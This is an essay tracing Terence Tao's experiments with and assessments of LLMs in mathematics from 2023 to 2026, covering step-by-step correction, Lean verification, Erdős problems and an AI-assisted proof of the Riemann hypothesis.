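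Tao advised reading every line of a mathematical argument produced by an LLM. In his June essay he wrote that the stylistic signals he normally used to "smell out" a hopelessly incorrect argument were of little use with LLM-generated mathematics. A person who misunderstands a subject often misuses its terms or dwells on the wrong points, so an expert can reject a bad paper quickly. An LLM writes in the style of good papers whether or not its argument works. Tao once asked GPT for the title and abstract of an imaginary talk on the Riemann hypothesis. The result sounded like a talk he would attend, but when he asked GPT to elaborate, the content was nonsense. He suggested that teachers have students criticize and fix a wrong answer from GPT, which would train the same kind of close reading.

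Tao found that GPT, like the undergraduate in his comparison, needed correction at each step of a long calculation. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of 20 steps has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout. Correcting each step before asking for the next prevents GPT from building on a false result.

Tao did not recommend asking an LLM whether a proof is correct. When a mathematician in the audience of the OpenAI panel asked if he had given GPT drafts of his own lemmas to find mistakes, he said that he didn't think checking correctness was a strength of language models, but that he hadn't really tried. His advice therefore rested on general experience rather than a test. It still makes sense because, in terms of his March comparison, the verdict "correct" is another draw from a probability kernel and can be wrong for the same reasons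 as the proof. A reported error is more useful because a person can check the line in question.

Formal verification can replace that verdict with a reliable one. Tao proposed having the LLM write its proof in a language such as Lean and sending any errors back to it until the proof passes. The LLM's unreliability would then matter much less, because Lean always rejects invalid steps. The LLM would also make Lean easier to use. A mathematician could explain a proof in ordinary language, and the LLM would translate it line by line, asking for clarification when needed. His hundred hours on a ten-page paper show why he wanted this help.

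Someone still has to read the statement being proved. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that Tao had translated into Lean with Copilot, probably without reviewing the result carefully enough. The translation used division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. The AI system AlphaProof quickly proved this unintended inequality, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. Tao remarked that a human might have noticed that the statement was suspiciously easy to prove. He expected the mistake to surface anyway once someone tried to use the inequality elsewhere in the project, provided the final theorems were stated correctly.

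In June 2023 Tao ranked the near- and medium-term risks of AI, without giving probabilities. He put malicious humans assisted by AI first, followed by malicious humans without it, the shutdown of beneficial uses because of panic, socioeconomic disruption and people using AI incorrectly. He put malfunctions of autonomous AI far below all of these. His examples of malicious use were spam and phishing, which AI was already making more convincing, and he thought defences against such misuse would also help contain malfunctioning AI in later decades. On the OpenAI panel he argued for partial automation that keeps people involved, pointing out that people automate much of driving, aviation and financial trading but rarely all of it, because of the risks. He thought AI could be very useful in this way even if nobody solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.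 The argument fits his own use of GPT and Copilot, where he could discard a bad suggestion before it did any harm, but it is weaker for systems that act faster than a person can check them.

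## Repeating the tests on later models, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Tao tried a prototype of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. He began with the vague question from March 2023 whose answer is Cramér's theorem. The Stack reported that this time the model identified the theorem and gave what Tao called "a perfectly satisfactory answer".

Tao then tried a similar question from MathOverflow, and o1 answered it perfectly. He warned that the MathOverflow page might have been in the training data, so o1 may have reproduced a published answer. The Cramér question was a better test, because he had mentioned it only once on Mastodon and had not fully revealed the answer. A memorized answer is good enough for someone who just wants the name of a theorem, but it is weak evidence of how o1 would handle a question that nobody has answered online.

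### Hints for a simulated graduate student

Tao then gave o1 a harder problem in complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, about a power series built from a bounded sequence. He had earlier asked GPT-4 to help write up a proof of the same result. The new model produced a correct and well-written solution, but only after many hints and a lot of prodding. It did not find the key ideas by itself and made some non-trivial mistakes.

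Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and wrote that earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. He soon apologized for implying that a single level of competence could describe human students, who learn and grow and may have other strengths, such as creativity or clear exposition. He considered a fixed rating fair for an individual model, which does not develop in that way, and changed his wording to a "static simulation" of a graduate student.

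The comparison is an expert's impression of a few conversations, and the two models had slightly different tasks, since GPT-4 helped with a write-up while o1 had to find the solution. Tao thought that after one or two more iterations, a model combined with computer algebra and proof assistants might reach the level of a competent graduate student. He expected a tool at that level to be significantly useful in research.

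He also asked o1 to start formalizing in Lean a derivation of one form of the prime number theorem from another. It had to split the argument into smaller lemmas and state each one, without proving any. For example, one form of the theorem is that the number of primes up to a large number x is roughly x/log x, and another is that the logarithms of those primes add up to roughly x. To get from the second to the first, one lemma could be that no logarithm in the sum exceeds log x, so there must be at least about x/log x primes. Another could be that most of the logarithms are close to log x, so there cannot be many more.

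Tao found o1's breakdown sensible, but its code contained several mistakes. He blamed the mistakes on training data that lacked up-to-date information about Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, and thought a model trained specifically on Lean and Mathlib could be extremely useful.

### A numerical search with ChatGPT

In early October 2025 Tao used ChatGPT to help answer a MathOverflow question about divisors. The sum of the divisors of N is written σ(N), so σ(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. A number N is highly abundant if σ(N) is larger than σ(m) for every smaller number m, as it is for 12. The question was whether Lₙ, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n, is always highly abundant. Tao's theoretical analysis suggested that it is not, but he needed specific numbers that satisfied certain inequalities.

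A counterexample consists of some Lₙ and a smaller number M with σ(M) at least as large as σ(Lₙ). One version of the argument builds M by dividing Lₙ by three primes just below n, then multiplying by three primes just above √n, by 4, and finally by the largest whole number that keeps M below Lₙ.

We can compare the two numbers using the ratio σ(N)/N. Removing a large prime q divides this ratio by 1 + 1/q. A prime p just above √n divides Lₙ only once, so adding a second copy multiplies the ratio by 1 + 1/(p(p + 1)). If p² and q are both close to n, these two effects almost cancel, and the factor of 4 can decide the comparison.

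For example, when n = 10,200, one can remove 10,177, 10,181 and 10,193 and add second copies of 101, 103 and 107. The second copies raise the ratio by about 277 parts in a million and the factor of 4 raises it by about 46, while the removals lower it by about 295. M is smaller than Lₙ by at most about 4 parts in a million. So σ(M) is larger than σ(Lₙ), and L₁₀,₂₀₀ is not highly abundant. The margin is small, and a poor choice of primes would not work.

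Tao first asked ChatGPT for a Python program to search for a counterexample. The program would have taken far too long to run, and his initial parameters would have made the search fail anyway. He then worked step by step with ChatGPT, which made rough calculations to find suitable values. ChatGPT also wrote a short Python script that verified the result. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says ChatGPT saved him hours solving a math problem* quotes him as having had "no issues with hallucinations". ChatGPT corrected several mathematical mistakes in his requests before writing code.

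Tao estimated that coding and debugging by hand would have taken hours. Without AI, he would probably have looked for a more theoretical argument instead of attempting a numerical search. His method followed his 2023 advice to correct each step before asking for the next. ChatGPT also wrote the checking script, but this matters little because a short program that tests a few inequalities is easy to read, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic with other software.

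### The forecast for 2026

In his June 2023 essay, Tao predicted that the AI of about 2026, "when used properly", would be "a trustworthy co-author" for mathematicians and people in many other fields. He assumed it would be integrated with tools such as formal proof verifiers, internet search and symbolic mathematics packages. He did not define a trustworthy co-author, and because the prediction depends on proper use, one could blame almost any failure on the user.

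In a public conversation at UCLA in March 2026, Tao said that AI literature search had surpassed traditional search (OpenAI's *Event Replay*, 2026). This is more favourable than the results of Alexander and colleagues, but their chatbots had to name an exact theorem, while Tao was looking for relevant papers. He also routinely used AI to write code, plot functions and carry out calculations for lemmas that he already knew how to prove. He had wanted symbolic software for these jobs in 2023, and the search for a counterexample had shown how a chatbot could do them with Python.

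Some of the best evidence about literature search comes from the roughly one thousand problems that Paul Erdős posed, which a website now tracks. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine of them and partial solutions to 11 more. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved within months, mostly through literature search.

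Erdős problem 728 was a test of AI combined with a proof verifier. In January 2026, AI systems solved it more or less autonomously and produced a proof in Lean. The problem is to find, given small positive constants c and ε, infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b are at least εn, a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and a + b is greater than n + c log n. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

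The original wording of Erdos problem #728 allows a trivial solution. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, so the division always works. The problem is only nontrivial if a and b are also kept somewhat smaller than n. Lean would have accepted the trivial solution to the original wording, though a commenter in the online discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI* thought that stating the problem formally would make a homework exercise for an introductory class.

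One way to approach the intended problem is to set n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k. The divisibility condition then becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. This holds for every m when k = 1. When k = 2, it holds for m = 3, because 10 divides 20, but fails for m = 4, because 15 does not divide 70. The difficulty is to satisfy the condition for infinitely many m while k grows at least as fast as c log n.

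Within days of Tao's posts about the solution, mathematicians noticed that its methods closely resembled those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance. Tao had earlier tested his totient program against a value that Pomerance published with two co-authors. Pomerance then wrote a short note showing that his earlier methods also solve the problem. Tao maintained that the AI solution was the first to address problem 728 explicitly, though partly because the problem was originally poorly formulated. A Lean check guarantees that a proof is valid, but it does not show whether the ideas are new or who should get credit, and people expect a good co-author to help with both.

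Tao was more interested in how quickly AI could write and rewrite the paper. Authors often avoid large-scale revisions because they take a long time and can introduce new errors. He thought that if AI wrote the text and Lean checked the argument, readers could have many versions of a proof at different levels of detail. He still preferred humans to write the most essential parts of the main paper.

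### An assistant or a peer?

OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that in March Tao called the current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, because AI now "saves more time than it wastes". He regarded them as useful assistants but not as peers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting his praise, but the conversation transcript also includes his reservations. He had not yet found AI useful at the deepest level of working on a problem, where he would use pen and paper or talk to a colleague.

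By then, AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 Erdős problems with fairly little human supervision. Most of these had received little attention, and Tao said that AI had not really helped with problems that mathematicians had already worked hard on. He also offered a rule that partly clarifies his old phrase "when used properly", which is that the amount of automation one can usefully employ is roughly proportional to how strict the verification is.

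In Patel's *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview from the same month, Tao argued that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, so that checking them was now the bottleneck. He gave an example from astronomy. Kepler based his third law of planetary motion on about six data points, and it turned out to be right. Johann Bode later found a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and both Uranus and Ceres fitted it when astronomers discovered them. But Neptune was far from where the pattern predicted, and the pattern proved to be a fluke.

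An unreliable model is more useful when a computer can check its proofs. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof. A computer can find that proof using Lean, whereas a mathematician without Lean might have to read 300 plausible arguments, of which about three are correct.

Tao was enthusiastic about working at this scale. In April 2026, he told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could now "solve thousands of problems at once" and study the results statistically (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*).

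### When proofs become abundant

By July Tao was more concerned about what happens after a proof is verified. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* describes his talk at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He said mathematicians might have 100,000-line verified proofs that no one understands, perhaps not even the people who wrote the prompts. Other mathematicians still have to understand a result, want to use it and eventually put it into textbooks, where engineers and physicists look for mathematics.

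On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate over credit that the announcement started. OpenAI had acknowledged that it could not rule out that de-identified data from other mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Its chief research officer said that no human or agent had looked at user data for the project.

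Three days later Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that LLMs could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. But they objected that companies treated such problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians a solution is a means to understanding. They also objected that companies often rushed to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work.

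Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, concluded that Tao's views had "radically shifted". This seems overstated for his views on the purpose of solving problems. In March Tao had already warned that much of a problem's value lies in the failed attempts, examples and partial results that people produce while working on it, and that an AI could deliver the requested proof without any of them.

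Tao's position on AI risk may have moved further. In 2023 he ranked malfunctions of autonomous AI far below other dangers. In September 2026 he supported a letter about existential risk from AI by 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, wrote that mathematicians could see clearly that "we should be very worried about the speed of development". Tao, also a Fellow, explained that his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign.

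In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech in October, Tao (2026) described a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". People could now obtain solutions to many open problems that had seemed difficult, increasingly often without special expertise, but most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even with massive computing power. He wrote that in his preferred future, AI would help sustain the mathematical community and the understanding behind applications of mathematics.

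### The Riemann hypothesis and the forecast

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes a release of around 17 million lines of Lean. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The day after the release, two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified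 it.

A reader can trust this proof without trusting Claude, but must trust Lean's checking program and the basic assumptions it allows, and confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts can read that statement because it takes only a few lines, even though they cannot read 17 million lines. In terms of Tao's 2023 comparison, Claude is still a probability kernel, and Lean filters its output. Lean does not check Claude's informal arguments, however good Claude's record with Lean may be.

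Tao's forecast therefore held up well for mathematics that Lean can check, and it was cautious in one respect. In the 2023 essay, he imagined AI helping graduate students write entry-level papers in less than a day, and by late 2026 AI had helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. But the trustworthy part was the model combined with a verifier, as his conditions had required. The forecast looks weaker for the "many other fields" he included. In his October slides, he contrasts AI's success in mathematics with its performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

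A co-author should also be able to explain the work to other people, and the Riemann proof was less satisfactory in this respect because it arrived without a paper. UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* summarizes Tao's reaction: digesting the proof would take time, and a human collaborator could help. The Clay Mathematics Institute took a similar position on its $1 million prize for a proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the prize rules require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, so a computer check alone is not enough.
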